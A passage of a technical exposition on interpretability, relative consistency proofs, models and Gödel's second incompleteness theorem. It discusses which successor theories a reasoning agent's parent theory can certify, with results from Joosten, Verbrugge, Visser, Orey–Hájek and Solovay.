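∀φ ∀p ∃q (Proof_S(φ, p) → Proof_H(φ^τ, q)).

**Smooth interpretability** is the version with a built-in bound, which the composition of interpretations also required:

∀x ∃y ∀v ≤ x ∃p ≤ y (Axiom_S(v) → Proof_H(v^τ, p)).

Theorems interpretability immediately gives relative consistency, by taking φ to be a contradiction. In S¹₂, smooth interpretability implies theorems interpretability. If a proof in S has code x, every axiom it uses has a code of at most x, so the y in the smooth version serves as y₀ in Joosten's size bound.

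Axioms interpretability, the version closest to Tarski's definition, causes trouble. It says that each axiom v up to x has some proof p in H, but it does not provide one number y that bounds a proof for all of them. The principle that supplies y is Σ1-collection:

∀v ≤ x ∃p σ(v, p) → ∃y ∀v ≤ x ∃p ≤ y σ(v, p),

for any Σ1 formula σ. S¹₂ does not prove this principle, and in S¹₂ axioms interpretability does not imply theorems interpretability. Joosten credits the counterexample to Visser (1991), in *The formalization of Interpretability*.

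W has to prove the claim for all proofs at once, including proofs with arbitrarily many axioms. Any actual proof uses finitely many axioms, so we can pick the longest of the inserted proofs. But proving in general that a longest one exists requires an induction that S¹₂ does not have.

Exponentiation helps in the other direction, from theorems interpretability to smooth interpretability. The conjunction of all axioms of S with codes up to x is a theorem of S, so its translation has a proof in H, and from that proof we can extract a proof of each translated axiom. This gives the bound y. But there may be about x axioms, each up to |x| digits long, so the code of the conjunction can be as large as x^x. Elementary arithmetic proves that x^x always exists, but S¹₂ does not.

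S¹₂ cannot prove the failed implication for arbitrary S, H and τ, but this is less of a problem for an agent that demands a certificate, because the agent has a proof of axioms interpretability for a particular translation. Joosten observes that whenever S¹₂ proves axioms interpretability for a particular translation, it also proves theorems interpretability for it. By Buss's theorem, such a proof yields a polynomial-time program that computes p from v. The length of p is therefore at most polynomial in the length of v, so S¹₂ can prove that a single bound covers every axiom up to x, and the smooth version follows.

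An agent that still wants collection can add it without creating a new inconsistency because, according to Cheng, elementary arithmetic interprets elementary arithmetic plus Σ1-collection.

### The contents of a certificate

W needs to prove only once that smooth interpretability implies relative consistency. Goris and Joosten (2019), in *Two series of formalized interpretability principles for weak systems of arithmetic*, include a version of this, for theories that extend a common base by one sentence, among the basic laws of interpretability that hold in every arithmetical theory containing S¹₂. For each new S, the agent then needs:

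- the translation τ, consisting of the domain formula and a formula for each symbol of S, with H's proofs that the domain is not empty and that the function formulas behave as functions;
- a method M, a program that takes any axiom v of S and outputs a proof of v^τ in H;
- a proof in W that M always works, which is to say a proof of ∀v (Axiom_S(v) → Proof_H(v^τ, M(v))).

The agent never has to run M. It reads M's code and checks one finite proof in W, which covers all the axioms.

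*Efficient Metamathematics* (Verbrugge 1993), a dissertation on the length of proofs, defines interpretability with a translation and a polynomial-time M, as Buss had suggested to Verbrugge. Neither was discussing agents, and the definition's use as a certificate comes from combining it with the theorem on relative consistency. Strictly speaking, M is redundant when W is S¹₂, because by Buss's theorem any proof in S¹₂ that the required proofs exist yields a program that finds them. The same holds for IΣ1 by the theorem of Parsons and Mints, though the program may be far too slow to run.

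For Peano arithmetic interpreted in ZF, M can be little more than a template. In ZF the whole numbers form a set ω. The induction axiom for a formula φ translates to the claim that if φ^τ holds of 0, and passes from each member of ω to the next, then it holds of every member. The proof in ZF uses separation to form the set of members of ω that satisfy φ^τ. Under the assumptions of the claim, this set contains 0 and the next number after each of its members, so it is ω. M writes out this argument with φ^τ filled in. The argument does not depend on φ, so it is easy to prove that the result is always a correct proof.

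Interpreting ZF plus V = L in ZF takes more work, and Verbrugge goes through it in detail. The separation axiom for φ requires {x ∈ z : φ^L(x)} to be constructible. It is, provided that some stage L_β contains z and agrees with the whole of L about φ. M has to write a proof in ZF that such stages exist, and it builds this proof up from the parts of φ:

- For "x belongs to y" and "x equals y" there is nothing to show, since every stage agrees with L about them.
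- "Not" needs no new stage, and "and" needs a stage that works for both parts.
- For "there is an x such that", M writes an argument that climbs. Start at any stage, move up to one that contains the witnesses required so far, repeat this once for each whole number, and take the union of all the stages reached.

No single proof in ZF does this for every φ at once, but the steps for each connective and quantifier follow a fixed pattern. Verbrugge proves that if the proof for each step has at most n^d symbols, where n is the length of the formula and d is large enough, the whole proof has at most n^(d+2). She concludes that a polynomial-time M exists.

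Logicians already knew that PRA proves that ZF plus V = L is consistent if ZF is. Verbrugge's analysis led her to conjecture that a theory about as strong as S¹₂ also proves this.

Some interpretations have no polynomial-time method for producing the required proofs. Verbrugge constructed theories that Peano arithmetic interprets, but only by translations for which some of these proofs are too long. She built these examples from sentences that refer to their own proofs. All the well-known interpretations she examined, including one for set theory with the negation of the continuum hypothesis, have short enough proofs.

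A checker also has to control how the certificate describes the axioms of S. Joosten and colleagues discuss a device that Solomon Feferman published in 1960. A sentence is an axiom* of Peano arithmetic if it is an axiom and the axioms with codes up to its own are jointly consistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the axioms* are exactly the usual axioms. Yet Peano arithmetic proves that the axioms* are consistent. Any proof from them uses some axiom* with the largest code. By definition, the axioms with codes up to that one are jointly consistent, and they include every axiom* in the proof, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction. A certificate that used such a description would establish nothing useful. The agent can rule it out by requiring that Axiom_S be a polynomial-time test, and the same one that the successor will run. Feferman's description is not a polynomial-time test, because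 it includes the Π1 claim that certain axioms are jointly consistent.

### Why this does not conflict with Gödel's theorem

Let both T and H be ZF, and let S be ZF plus V = L. PRA proves Con(T) → Con(S), and so does T, since T includes the arithmetic of PRA. To derive Con(S), T would also have to prove Con(T), which it cannot do if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. From the conditional, the agent learns that adopting V = L adds no new risk of inconsistency. If S is inconsistent, then so is T, and the agent's earlier decisions already rested on an inconsistent theory. An agent with this replacement rule accepts the conditional, whereas the tiling agent required Con(S). The conditional does not settle whether the agent should rely on a particular theorem of S, because the translation may change what the theorem means.

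The logician Sergei Artemov has defended a stronger claim, that Peano arithmetic does prove its own consistency. His notion of proof resembles the certificate. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) defines a selector proof as an operation that supplies a proof for each case, together with a proof that the operation always succeeds. In a certificate the cases are the axioms of S. In Artemov's application they are the numbers n, and the claim for each n is "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic". Peano arithmetic proves each of these claims, and also proves that a particular method supplies all the proofs. According to *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025), Artemov holds that this series of claims is the right way to express consistency in arithmetic. The single sentence Con(PA), which combines all the cases, remains unprovable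 in Peano arithmetic. Selector proofs add no new theorems to Peano arithmetic, as *Provability of Consistency* (2026) points out.

For an agent, a selector proof of this kind is too easy to obtain. Take any T that contains enough arithmetic, consistent or not. Given n, the method checks whether n codes a proof of a contradiction in T. If it does not, the record of the check becomes a proof in T that it does not. If it does, T proves everything, including the claim that n codes no such proof. The method therefore succeeds even when T is inconsistent. (This follows from Σ1-completeness and the fact that a contradiction implies everything; Artemov's own selectors use more informative arguments.)

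The trick can fail when the theory being checked is stronger than the one supplying the proofs, because a contradiction in the stronger theory need not give one in the weaker. *Properties of Selector Proofs* reports that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently found that Peano arithmetic has no selector proof of the consistency of Peano arithmetic plus Con(PA). It does have selector proofs of consistency for some smaller extensions, which add weakened "slow" consistency statements.

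### Using a host that T proves consistent

T does not have to assume Con(H) if H is weak enough for T to prove it consistent. Suppose T contains W and proves Con(H), and a certificate establishes Con(H) → Con(S). Then T proves Con(S).

ZFC, for example, proves Con(PA). It proves that the whole numbers form a set, defines truth for sentences about that set, and shows that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true, that the rules preserve truth and that 0 ≠ 0 is false. Let H be Peano arithmetic and S finite set theory. Ackermann's coding supplies the translation, so an agent that reasons in ZFC can prove S consistent and build a component that reasons in S. The agent could also prove S consistent directly, by describing a structure that satisfies its axioms. Going through a host lets the agent prove Con(PA) once and then use it for every theory with a certificate that Peano arithmetic interprets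 it.

Weaker parents have fewer hosts to choose from. Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, and IΣ1 is equivalent to one of them, so an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can use IΣ1 as a host. Joosten notes that PRA also proves each of its own finite parts consistent, so it proves that Robinson arithmetic is consistent. Robinson arithmetic interprets Chen's set theory, which has an axiom of infinity but no power sets. If PRA can verify Chen's translation, then an agent whose axioms concern only whole numbers can prove that a theory of infinite sets is consistent. Verbrugge reports that elementary arithmetic does not prove even Robinson arithmetic consistent, so it is too weak for this.

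By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T cannot prove outright that a successor containing T is consistent, whichever host theory is used. An agent that keeps all its axioms and adds more can therefore get at most a conditional result from a certificate, namely that the successor is consistent if the host is.

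## Why does Gödel's second theorem block some proofs that a model exists?

A certificate of interpretation shows the parent that the successor is consistent if the host is. To prove Con(S) unconditionally, the parent can try to describe a model of S, which is a structure in which every axiom of S is true. A model would establish consistency because no structure makes a contradiction true. The parent has to carry out the whole argument in T, so T must be able to express statements about structures and about truth in them.

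### Stating in T that S has a model

Let T be ZFC, and let the language of S have a single relation symbol R with two places. A structure M for this language consists of a non-empty set D, the domain, and a set E of ordered pairs from D, which are the pairs R is true of. A formula with free variables has a truth value only once we say what the variables stand for. An assignment does this by giving each variable an object in D. The truth definition for M is a function that takes a formula's code and an assignment and returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false", by these rules:

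- R(x, y) gets 1 if the objects assigned to x and y form a pair in E, and x = y gets 1 if they are the same object;
- ¬φ gets 1 if φ gets 0, φ ∧ ψ gets 1 if both φ and ψ do, and likewise for the other connectives;
- ∀x φ gets 1 if φ gets 1 whichever object in D we assign to x, and ∃x φ gets 1 if φ gets 1 for at least one.

ZFC proves that exactly one such function exists. The proof builds a table of values for the shortest formulas, then tables for longer ones. Because D is a set, each table is a set, and so is their union.

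"S has a model" is now a single sentence of ZFC: there is a structure M in which every v with Axiom_S(v) gets the value 1. One quantifier covers all the axioms, even if there are infinitely many.

T derives Con(S) from this sentence in the same way that ZFC derives Con(PA). T proves by induction on the length of proofs that every theorem of S is true in M. No contradiction is true in M, so S does not prove one. In set theory the converse also holds, so consistency is equivalent to having a model, as Jech notes in *On Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*.

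Peano arithmetic cannot quantify over infinite sets, but its formulas can describe some infinite structures. Berarducci and Mamino (2021), in *Provability Logic*, identify a model with the set of formulas that hold in it, which may mention particular objects of the model. They require this set to be defined by a Σ2 formula, one of the form "for some x, for every y, ...". They show that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes that it has a model of this kind.

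### When Gödel's theorem blocks the proof

Suppose T proves Con(S) → Con(T). If T also proved that S has a model, it would prove Con(S), and therefore Con(T). By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T cannot prove Con(T), so it cannot prove that S has a model.

If T does not prove the conditional, Gödel's theorem does not rule out a proof in T that S has a model, though T may lack one for some other reason. For example, let S be Robinson arithmetic plus Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If some even number were a counterexample, Robinson arithmetic could verify it, and S would be inconsistent. T can therefore prove that S has a model only if it can prove Goldbach's conjecture.

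T proves the conditional Con(S) → Con(T) if it can prove that S contains all of T's axioms. By the theorem on relative consistency, it is also enough to have a certificate that S interprets T, which is the earlier certificate with the two theories exchanged, so that S is now the host. Gödel's second theorem therefore also prevents a consistent T from proving that some weaker successors have models. Suppose an agent that reasons in ZFC wants to drop the axiom of choice and continue with ZF. Choice holds among the constructible sets, so ZF interprets ZFC, and ZFC proves Con(ZF) → Con(ZFC). If ZFC is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that ZF has a model.

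If we drop replacement from ZFC instead of choice, ZFC can prove that the remaining axioms have a model. *Set theory for category theory* (Shulman 2008) defines the stages V_α of the universe of sets: V_0 is empty, V_(α+1) is the set of all subsets of V_α, and a limit stage is the union of the earlier ones. The stage V_(ω+ω) is therefore the union of V_0, V_1, V_2, ..., V_ω, V_(ω+1), V_(ω+2), .... It contains an infinite set, and it contains the power set of each of its members, because a power set appears within two stages of the set itself. The other axioms of ZFC also hold there, except replacement, which fails because each of the ordinals ω, ω+1, ω+2, ... belongs to V_(ω+ω) but the set of all of them does not. ZFC proves that V_(ω+ω) is a set, so it proves that ZFC without replacement has a model.

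The table shows how the condition works out for several pairs of theories. "No" assumes that T is consistent.

| T | S | Does T prove Con(S)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC | Peano arithmetic | yes | the whole numbers form a set |
| ZFC | ZFC without replacement | yes | V_(ω+ω) is a set |
| ZFC | ZF | no | ZF interprets ZFC |
| ZF | ZF plus V = L | no | S contains T |
| Peano arithmetic | IΣ1 | yes | Peano arithmetic proves each of its finite parts consistent |
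| Peano arithmetic | finite set theory | no | finite set theory interprets Peano arithmetic |

The condition concerns what T can prove about S, which may differ from what is true of S. For example, Peano arithmetic proves Feferman's axioms* consistent, but it cannot prove that they are the same as its own axioms, so it does not prove that their consistency implies Con(PA). Cheng, following Visser, notes more generally that one theory may be part of another without a given theory being able to prove it. This difference doesn't matter to the agent if S has a computable list of axioms, because the derivation of the Löbian obstacle shows that a consistent T cannot prove Con(S) if S actually contains T.

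Jech proves the case S = T directly in terms of models, for any set theory with finitely many axioms. Write M < N if the model N has a copy of the model M among its objects. The same sentences are then true in M as are true of the copy according to N. Let K be a sentence that set theory proves equivalent to

for every model M there is a model N < M in which K is false.

Suppose set theory proved that a model exists. That theorem would be true in every model, so every model would have another below it.

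If K is true, then K is false in some model N. Because K is false in N, some model M < N has no model below it in which K is false. But then M is a counterexample to K.

Suppose K is false. Then there is a model M such that K is true in every model below M. Pick a model N below M and a model P below N. Since K is true in N, there is a model Q below P in which K is false. But Q is also below M, so K must be true in Q, which is a contradiction.

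Both cases end in a contradiction, so a consistent set theory does not prove that it has a model.

### Why the constructible sets are not enough

ZF proves that every axiom of ZF plus V = L holds among the constructible sets, yet it cannot prove that this theory has a model. It proves the translation φ^L separately for each axiom φ. To combine these infinitely many theorems into one, ZF would need a formula True_L(x) for which it proved, for every sentence φ,

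True_L(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ^L.

The construction that worked for M fails for L, the class of constructible sets, because L is too big to be a set. Assignments can use any constructible set, so even the table for the shortest formulas is not a set. For each fixed n, ZF can define truth in L for formulas with at most n quantifiers. But the definition grows with n, and no single definition covers every formula.

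Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth rules out any other way of writing True_L. By this theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a formula True(x) for which it proves True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ in its language. If a theory had such a formula, Gödel's method of self-reference would give a sentence λ that the theory proves equivalent to ¬True(⌜λ⌝). The theory would then prove λ equivalent to its own negation.

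Now suppose ZF had the formula True_L. In ZF plus V = L, every set is constructible, so φ^L is equivalent to φ, and True_L defines truth for all sentences of that theory. By Tarski's theorem, ZF plus V = L is then inconsistent. But ZF interprets that theory, so ZF is inconsistent too.

ZF comes close to proving that it has a model. For each finite list of its axioms, ZF proves that some stage V_α satisfies them all, by the same kind of climbing argument that finds a stage L_β agreeing with L about a formula. ZF also proves the compactness theorem, which says that a theory has a model if each of its finite parts has one. But ZF cannot combine these results, because the compactness theorem needs the single statement "every finite list of axioms of ZF has a model", and ZF proves only a separate theorem for each list.

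A relative interpretation does not need the combined statement. Dowek and Miquel (2023), in *Relative normalization*, contrast it with the usual way of proving consistency, which assigns each formula of S a truth value in a structure. A relative interpretation instead translates each formula into a formula of the host theory H, which expresses that the truth value would be 1. H therefore needs no set to serve as the domain, and no assignments, because free variables stay free after translation. Dowek and Miquel conclude that the method also works where H cannot prove that S has a model.

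Dowek and Miquel then use this approach to prove normalization, the property that every way of simplifying a proof step by step ends. For each proof in S, H proves that some number bounds the length of the simplification. This is a Σ1 sentence, so H could be consistent and the sentence still be false. They therefore have to assume that H is 1-consistent, meaning that the Σ1 sentences it proves are true.

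### From Con(S) to an interpretation

Whenever T does prove Con(S), it also interprets S. Joosten sketches the proof, which carries out inside T a construction that Leon Henkin devised in 1949 to show that every consistent theory has a model. The model's objects are names:

1. For each formula φ(x), add a new constant c_φ to the language of S, and the axiom ∃x φ(x) → φ(c_φ). If anything satisfies φ, the new constant names an example.
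2. List all the sentences of the enlarged language and go through them in order. Accept a sentence if it is consistent with the axioms and everything accepted so far. Otherwise accept its negation.
3. Use the constants as objects. Two constants c and d count as equal if step 2 accepted "c = d", and R holds of c and d if step 2 accepted "R(c, d)".

A sentence is true in this structure exactly when step 2 accepted it. No program can carry out step 2 in general, because it would have to decide whether theories are consistent. But an arithmetical formula can define the set of accepted sentences, and from it we get a domain formula and a translation of each symbol of S. Joosten states a version in which T also proves Prov_S(⌜φ⌝) → φ^τ for every sentence φ.

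The formula "Step 2 accepted φ" defines truth in the structure. Tarski's theorem allows this because the formula defines which sentences are true of the constants, and these may differ from what T proves about its own objects.

The construction appears to need a lot of induction. Joosten explains how to avoid this with a definable cut, a formula that the theory proves to hold of 0 and, whenever it holds of a number, of the next number and every smaller one. The theory may not prove that the formula holds of all numbers. If the construction uses only numbers in a cut, it works in any T that contains S¹₂, and it is enough for T to prove that no number in the cut codes a contradiction in S, instead of proving Con(S) in full.

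According to Cheng, the construction is also the main tool in Visser's *From Tarski to Gödel* (2018), which derives Gödel's second theorem from Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth.

But a theory can interpret S without being able to prove Con(S). Every theory interprets itself by translating each symbol as itself, so if interpreting a theory were enough to prove it consistent, every theory would prove its own consistency. T interprets S in all six rows of the table above, but in three of them it cannot prove Con(S).

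### What a model can add

Suppose T proves that M is a model of S, and also that M is right about a particular sentence φ, meaning that if φ is true in M then φ. T has already shown that every theorem of S is true in M, so it proves

Prov_S(⌜φ⌝) → φ.

The tiling agent lacked this implication. With it, the parent can rely on a proof of φ before the successor finds it. With only a certificate, the parent can infer "H proves φ^τ" from "S proves φ", but to infer φ^τ itself, it must either see the proof or have some reason to trust H.

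If a parent reasons in ZFC and its successor reasons in Peano arithmetic, the model is the set of whole numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication. For each arithmetical sentence, ZFC proves that the sentence holds in this model exactly when it is true. So if the successor proves that the pump starts at some step, the parent can conclude that it does. If the successor instead uses ZFC without replacement, the model V_(ω+ω) contains the ordinary whole numbers and every set of them, so the parent can also rely on the successor's theorems about sets of whole numbers.

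Other models of Peano arithmetic contain extra numbers. We can build one by adding a constant c, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite set of these axioms holds in the ordinary numbers if c is large enough, so by compactness some model satisfies all of them along with the axioms of Peano arithmetic. In that model c is greater than every ordinary number. Logicians call such a model, and its extra numbers, non-standard.

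Henkin's construction can produce a non-standard model. Suppose T is Peano arithmetic plus Con(PA), S is Peano arithmetic, and ¬Con(PA) comes first in the list in step 2. T can prove Gödel's second theorem, and therefore that ¬Con(PA) is consistent with Peano arithmetic, so step 2 accepts ¬Con(PA). In the resulting model, some number codes a proof of 0 ≠ 0. T proves that no ordinary number does, so the code is non-standard. A pump that starts when a search finds such a proof therefore starts at a non-standard step in this model, but never starts in reality.

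The parent can still rely on a model of this kind to show that the valve stays shut. The model contains all the ordinary numbers and matches T on what happens at each ordinary step, so if the valve never opens in the model, it never opens at an ordinary step. But the parent could already infer this from Con(S). If T proves nothing more about the model's numbers, a proof that the model exists gives the parent no more than a proof of Con(S) would.

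*On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (Suzuki and Yokoyama, 2026) restates Gödel's theorem in terms of models. Suppose a theory T can prove that every consistent theory has a model. If T has a model, then it has one in which "T has no model" is true. In that model, a non-standard number codes a proof of a contradiction in T.

The limit still applies if we allow only models with standard numbers, which logicians call ω-models when the theory is about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. John Steel proved that if T has an ω-model that a single set of numbers can code, then so does T plus the claim that T has no such ω-model. Suzuki and Yokoyama obtain Steel's theorem by replacing "T proves φ" with "φ is true in every such ω-model of T" and showing that this notion meets the three conditions on provability that Gödel's theorem uses. Every true sentence of arithmetic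 holds in an ω-model, so adding all these sentences to T as axioms would still not be enough to prove that T has such an ω-model.

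## Which successor theories can be interpreted, and which cannot?

Robinson arithmetic (Q) cannot prove that addition is associative. Ferreira and Ferreira, in *Interpretability in Robinson's Q*, describe a structure that shows why. It consists of the ordinary whole numbers and two infinite objects, a and b, each of which is its own "next number". Adding a whole number to a or b leaves it unchanged, but anything + a is b, and anything + b is a. With a suitable multiplication, all the axioms of Q hold, yet (0 + a) + a is b, while 0 + (a + a) is a.

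Q can still interpret some stronger theories, because we can choose an interpretation's domain to leave out objects like a and b and keep only numbers that Q can prove well behaved. Let Q⁺ be Q with the associative, commutative and distributive laws added. Edward Nelson interpreted Q⁺ in Q in about six pages of a 1986 book. Interpreting induction requires definable cuts.

### Getting induction from a definable cut

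Suppose S has an induction axiom for φ, a formula in which every quantifier has an explicit bound. Q⁺ may be unable to prove this axiom, but it can prove that induction never breaks down between one number and the next. Let I(x) be the formula

if φ holds of 0, and passes from each number up to x to the next number, then φ holds of x.

I(0) is trivial. Assume I(x), and suppose that φ holds of 0 and passes from each number up to x + 1 to the next. By I(x), φ holds of x, so it also holds of x + 1, which gives I(x + 1). Proving in Q⁺ that I holds of every number would require induction, so the interpretation uses only numbers that satisfy I.

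The domain must be closed under addition and multiplication, but the numbers satisfying I might not be. The numbers x for which I holds of every number up to and including x form a definable cut, which we can again call I. Robert Solovay found a way to shorten any cut until it is closed under both operations.

1. Let J₀(x) say that y + x is in I whenever y is in I. Taking y = 0 shows that everything in J₀ is in I. Suppose u and v are in J₀ and y is in I. Then y + u is in I, and so is (y + u) + v. By the associative law this is y + (u + v), so u + v is in J₀.
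2. Let J(x) say that y·x is in J₀ whenever y is in J₀. Taking y = 1 shows that everything in J is in J₀. If u and v are in J and y is in J₀, then y·u is in J₀, and so is (y·u)·v, which is y·(u·v). So u·v is in J. The sum u + v is in J too, because y·(u + v) is y·u + y·v and J₀ is closed under addition.

J is still a cut, so it contains every number below any of its members. The quantifiers in φ range only over such numbers, so φ means the same inside J as outside. Q⁺ therefore proves the translated induction axiom for φ, where the translation takes J as the domain and leaves the arithmetical symbols unchanged.

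The same construction handles any finite number of induction axioms. To interpret induction for all bounded formulas at once, Ferreira and Ferreira first interpret S¹₂ in Q. They can do this because they show that S¹₂ needs only finitely many axioms, since a single formula can simulate all the formulas to which its induction applies. Within S¹₂, the numbers that are the binary length |x| of some x satisfy induction for every bounded formula. Composing the two interpretations therefore shows that Q interprets induction for all bounded formulas.

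Shortening the cut further adds functions that grow faster than any polynomial, such as x^|x|. Q also interprets Euclidean geometry and a theory in which one can develop Riemann integration up to the fundamental theorem of calculus. An agent could therefore adopt a fair amount of ordinary mathematics with a certificate that interprets it in Q, which has no induction.

### The limit at exponentiation

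Solovay's method does not extend to powers. We could try the numbers x for which y^x is in J whenever y is in J. If u and v have this property, then so does u·v, because (y^u)^v is y^(u·v). But u^v may not have it, because exponentiation is not associative. For example, (2^3)^2 is 64, while 2^(3^2) is 512.

Alex Wilkie proved that no other method works either, so Q does not interpret elementary arithmetic, which has bounded induction and exponentiation. Ferreira and Ferreira give the proof in two parts.

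Q does not interpret S¹₂ + Con(Q). Since S¹₂ + Con(Q) has finitely many axioms, if Q interpreted it, S¹₂ could prove that the interpretation is correct and therefore that Con(Q) implies Con(S¹₂ + Con(Q)). S¹₂ + Con(Q) would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent, and so would Q, because Q interprets it.

They also show that elementary arithmetic does interpret S¹₂ plus Con(Q). Consider the sequence 2, 4, 16, 65,536, ..., in which each term is 2 to the power of the term before. Elementary arithmetic can define a cut of numbers x for which this sequence has an x-th term. Suppose a number in the cut coded a proof of a contradiction in Q. Gerhard Gentzen's method for removing detours from proofs can lengthen a proof enormously, but elementary arithmetic can prove that the longer proof exists when the original is in the cut. The proof without detours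 yields a finite list of numerical instances of Q's axioms, such as 3 + (4 + 1) = (3 + 4) + 1, that contradict one another. But elementary arithmetic can prove that all these instances are true by evaluating them. So no number in the cut codes a proof of a contradiction in Q.

If Q interpreted elementary arithmetic, composing the two interpretations would interpret S¹₂ plus Con(Q) in Q, which is impossible.

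### Separate certificates may not combine

ZF interprets ZF plus V = L, and it also interprets ZF plus the negation of the continuum hypothesis. But V = L implies the continuum hypothesis, so an agent that adopted both new axioms would have an inconsistent theory.

Two new axioms can each be interpretable without being interpretable together, even if both are true. Solovay's example again uses the sequence 2, 4, 16, 65,536, .... In a structure that satisfies bounded induction but where some powers of 2 do not exist, the sequence has a last term. A is the statement that if powers do not always exist, the last term is in an even position, and B is the same statement with "odd" in place of "even". Both are true of the ordinary numbers because powers always exist there.

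Q interprets bounded induction plus A. If the last term is in an odd position, the interpretation restricts the domain to the numbers x for which 2^x exists. This removes only the last term of the sequence, so the new last term is in an even position. The same method works for B. But A and B together imply that powers always exist, so Q cannot interpret bounded induction plus both.

An agent that has approved two additions separately therefore needs a new certificate before it adopts both.

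### A successor that proves the parent consistent

The proof that Q does not interpret S¹₂ + Con(Q) also works for other parents. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1985 that no consistent T interprets Q + Con(T). *Friedman-reflexivity* (Visser 2022) explains that proving this with S¹₂ in place of Q is enough, because Q + Con(T) and S¹₂ + Con(T) interpret each other. Q + Con(T) interprets S¹₂ + Con(T) by restricting the numbers to a cut in which the axioms of S¹₂ hold. Con(T) still holds in the cut, because it means that no number codes a contradiction in T, and a cut only removes numbers.

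The proof for S¹₂ is as follows.

1. Suppose T interprets S¹₂ + Con(T). This theory has finitely many axioms, so a single proof in T covers all their translations, and S¹₂ can check it.
2. By the theorem on relative consistency, S¹₂ proves Con(T) → Con(S¹₂ + Con(T)).
3. S¹₂ + Con(T) therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
4. Since T interprets an inconsistent theory, T is inconsistent.

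A successor's theory S can be uninterpretable in the parent's theory T even if S does not contain T. For example, Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot interpret Q plus Con(PA), although Q has no induction axioms. An agent that requires S to be interpretable in T can therefore never approve a successor that proves T consistent. Requiring T to prove Con(S) instead does not help, because T interprets every theory that it proves consistent. The obstacle does not extend to the negation of Con(PA), since PA interprets PA plus ¬Con(PA).

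### The Orey–Hájek theorem

For many parents, a theorem due to Steven Orey and Petr Hájek determines exactly which successors they interpret. It applies when T is reflexive, meaning that T proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. Peano arithmetic and ZF are both reflexive. Let Con_n(S) say that no contradiction follows from the axioms of S with codes up to n. (Joosten also limits the complexity of the formulas in the proof, which matters when T is weak.)

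**Theorem.** A reflexive theory T interprets S if and only if, for every number n, T proves Con_n(S).

T has to prove Con_n(S) separately for each n, but it does not have to prove the single sentence "for every n, Con_n(S)", which is equivalent to Con(S).

Suppose first that T interprets S, and choose n. Only finitely many axioms of S have codes up to n, and T proves their translations using only finitely many of its own axioms. These proofs are finite, so T can prove that they are correct. It can therefore prove that any contradiction from those axioms of S would yield a contradiction from those axioms of T. Because T is reflexive, it proves that this finite set of its axioms is consistent, so it proves Con_n(S).

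For the other direction, suppose T proves Con_n(S) for every n. If T also proved Con(S), Henkin's construction would give an interpretation. T may not prove Con(S), so the proof applies Feferman's device to S. This gives a theory S* that keeps an axiom v of S only if the axioms of S with codes up to v are consistent.

1. T proves Con(S*), just as Peano arithmetic proves its own axioms* consistent.
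2. Henkin's construction then gives a translation τ for which T proves Prov_S*(⌜φ⌝) → φ^τ, for every sentence φ.
3. Let v be any axiom of S. T proves that v is an axiom of S, which is a mechanical check, and by assumption it proves that the axioms up to v are consistent. So T proves that v is an axiom of S*.
4. T therefore proves v^τ.

T may be unable to prove that S* contains all the axioms of S, so it does not obtain Con(S) from Con(S*). *Peano's Smart Children* (Visser 1989) describes systems like S* as having built-in consistency, because they discard any proof whose axioms turn out to be inconsistent.

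A certificate can rely on this theorem, although it must not use Feferman's device to describe the successor's axioms. The device appears only in the construction of τ, and the certificate still uses the ordinary mechanical test for the axioms of S.

According to Joosten, S¹₂ proves that if T proves Con_n(S) for every n, then T interprets S. A designer could therefore give the agent a program that outputs a proof in T of Con_n(S) for each n, with a proof in S¹₂ that the program always works, and leave it to the theorem to supply the translation. (This kind of certificate is an inference from Joosten's result, which is not about agents.)

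### Successors with finitely many axioms

Suppose T is reflexive and S has finitely many axioms. If n is at least as large as all their codes, Con_n(S) is the same as Con(S). By the Orey–Hájek theorem, if T interprets S, then T proves Con(S). Conversely, if T proves Con(S), then T interprets S by Henkin's construction. So the two methods approve the same successors in this case.

For a reflexive parent, relative interpretation can approve more than a consistency proof only if the successor has infinitely many axioms, as ZF plus V = L does. A parent that is not reflexive can interpret a successor with finitely many axioms without proving it consistent, as Q does with itself.

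This also means that an agent using ZF cannot keep all its axioms and move to a finitely axiomatised successor by either method. No such successor in the language of set theory is consistent. *Finite axiomatizations extending ZFC*, a post on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, attributes the corresponding result for ZFC to Richard Montague. Any extension of ZF by finitely many axioms proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. If a finite list of axioms implied all of ZF, it would be one of its own finite parts, and so would prove its own consistency.

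### Gödel–Bernays set theory

With a richer language, finitely many axioms are enough. Gödel–Bernays set theory, or GB, has variables for classes as well as for sets. A class is a collection of sets that may be too large to be a set, such as the class of all sets. Where ZF has a separate replacement axiom for each formula that assigns an object to each member of a set, GB has a single axiom about classes. If a class assigns an object to each member of a set, those objects form a set. A few more axioms for building classes guarantee that every formula that quantifies only over sets defines a class.

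An agent might prefer GB because it has a finite list of axioms and some of its proofs are much shorter. GB also seems safe. According to MathWorld's *von Neumann-Bernays-Gödel Set Theory*, GB proves a statement about sets if and only if ZF does, which means GB is conservative over ZF for these statements.

ZF does not interpret GB if ZF is consistent. ZF is reflexive and GB has finitely many axioms, so if ZF interpreted GB, it would prove Con(GB). GB contains ZF, so ZF would also prove Con(ZF), which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

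If ZF is consistent, we cannot interpret GB in it by representing each class with a formula that defines it, together with any sets the formula mentions as parameters. The translation of "x belongs to the class" would be "the formula is true of x", which requires one definition of truth for all formulas of set theory. By Tarski's theorem, ZF has no such definition if it is consistent.

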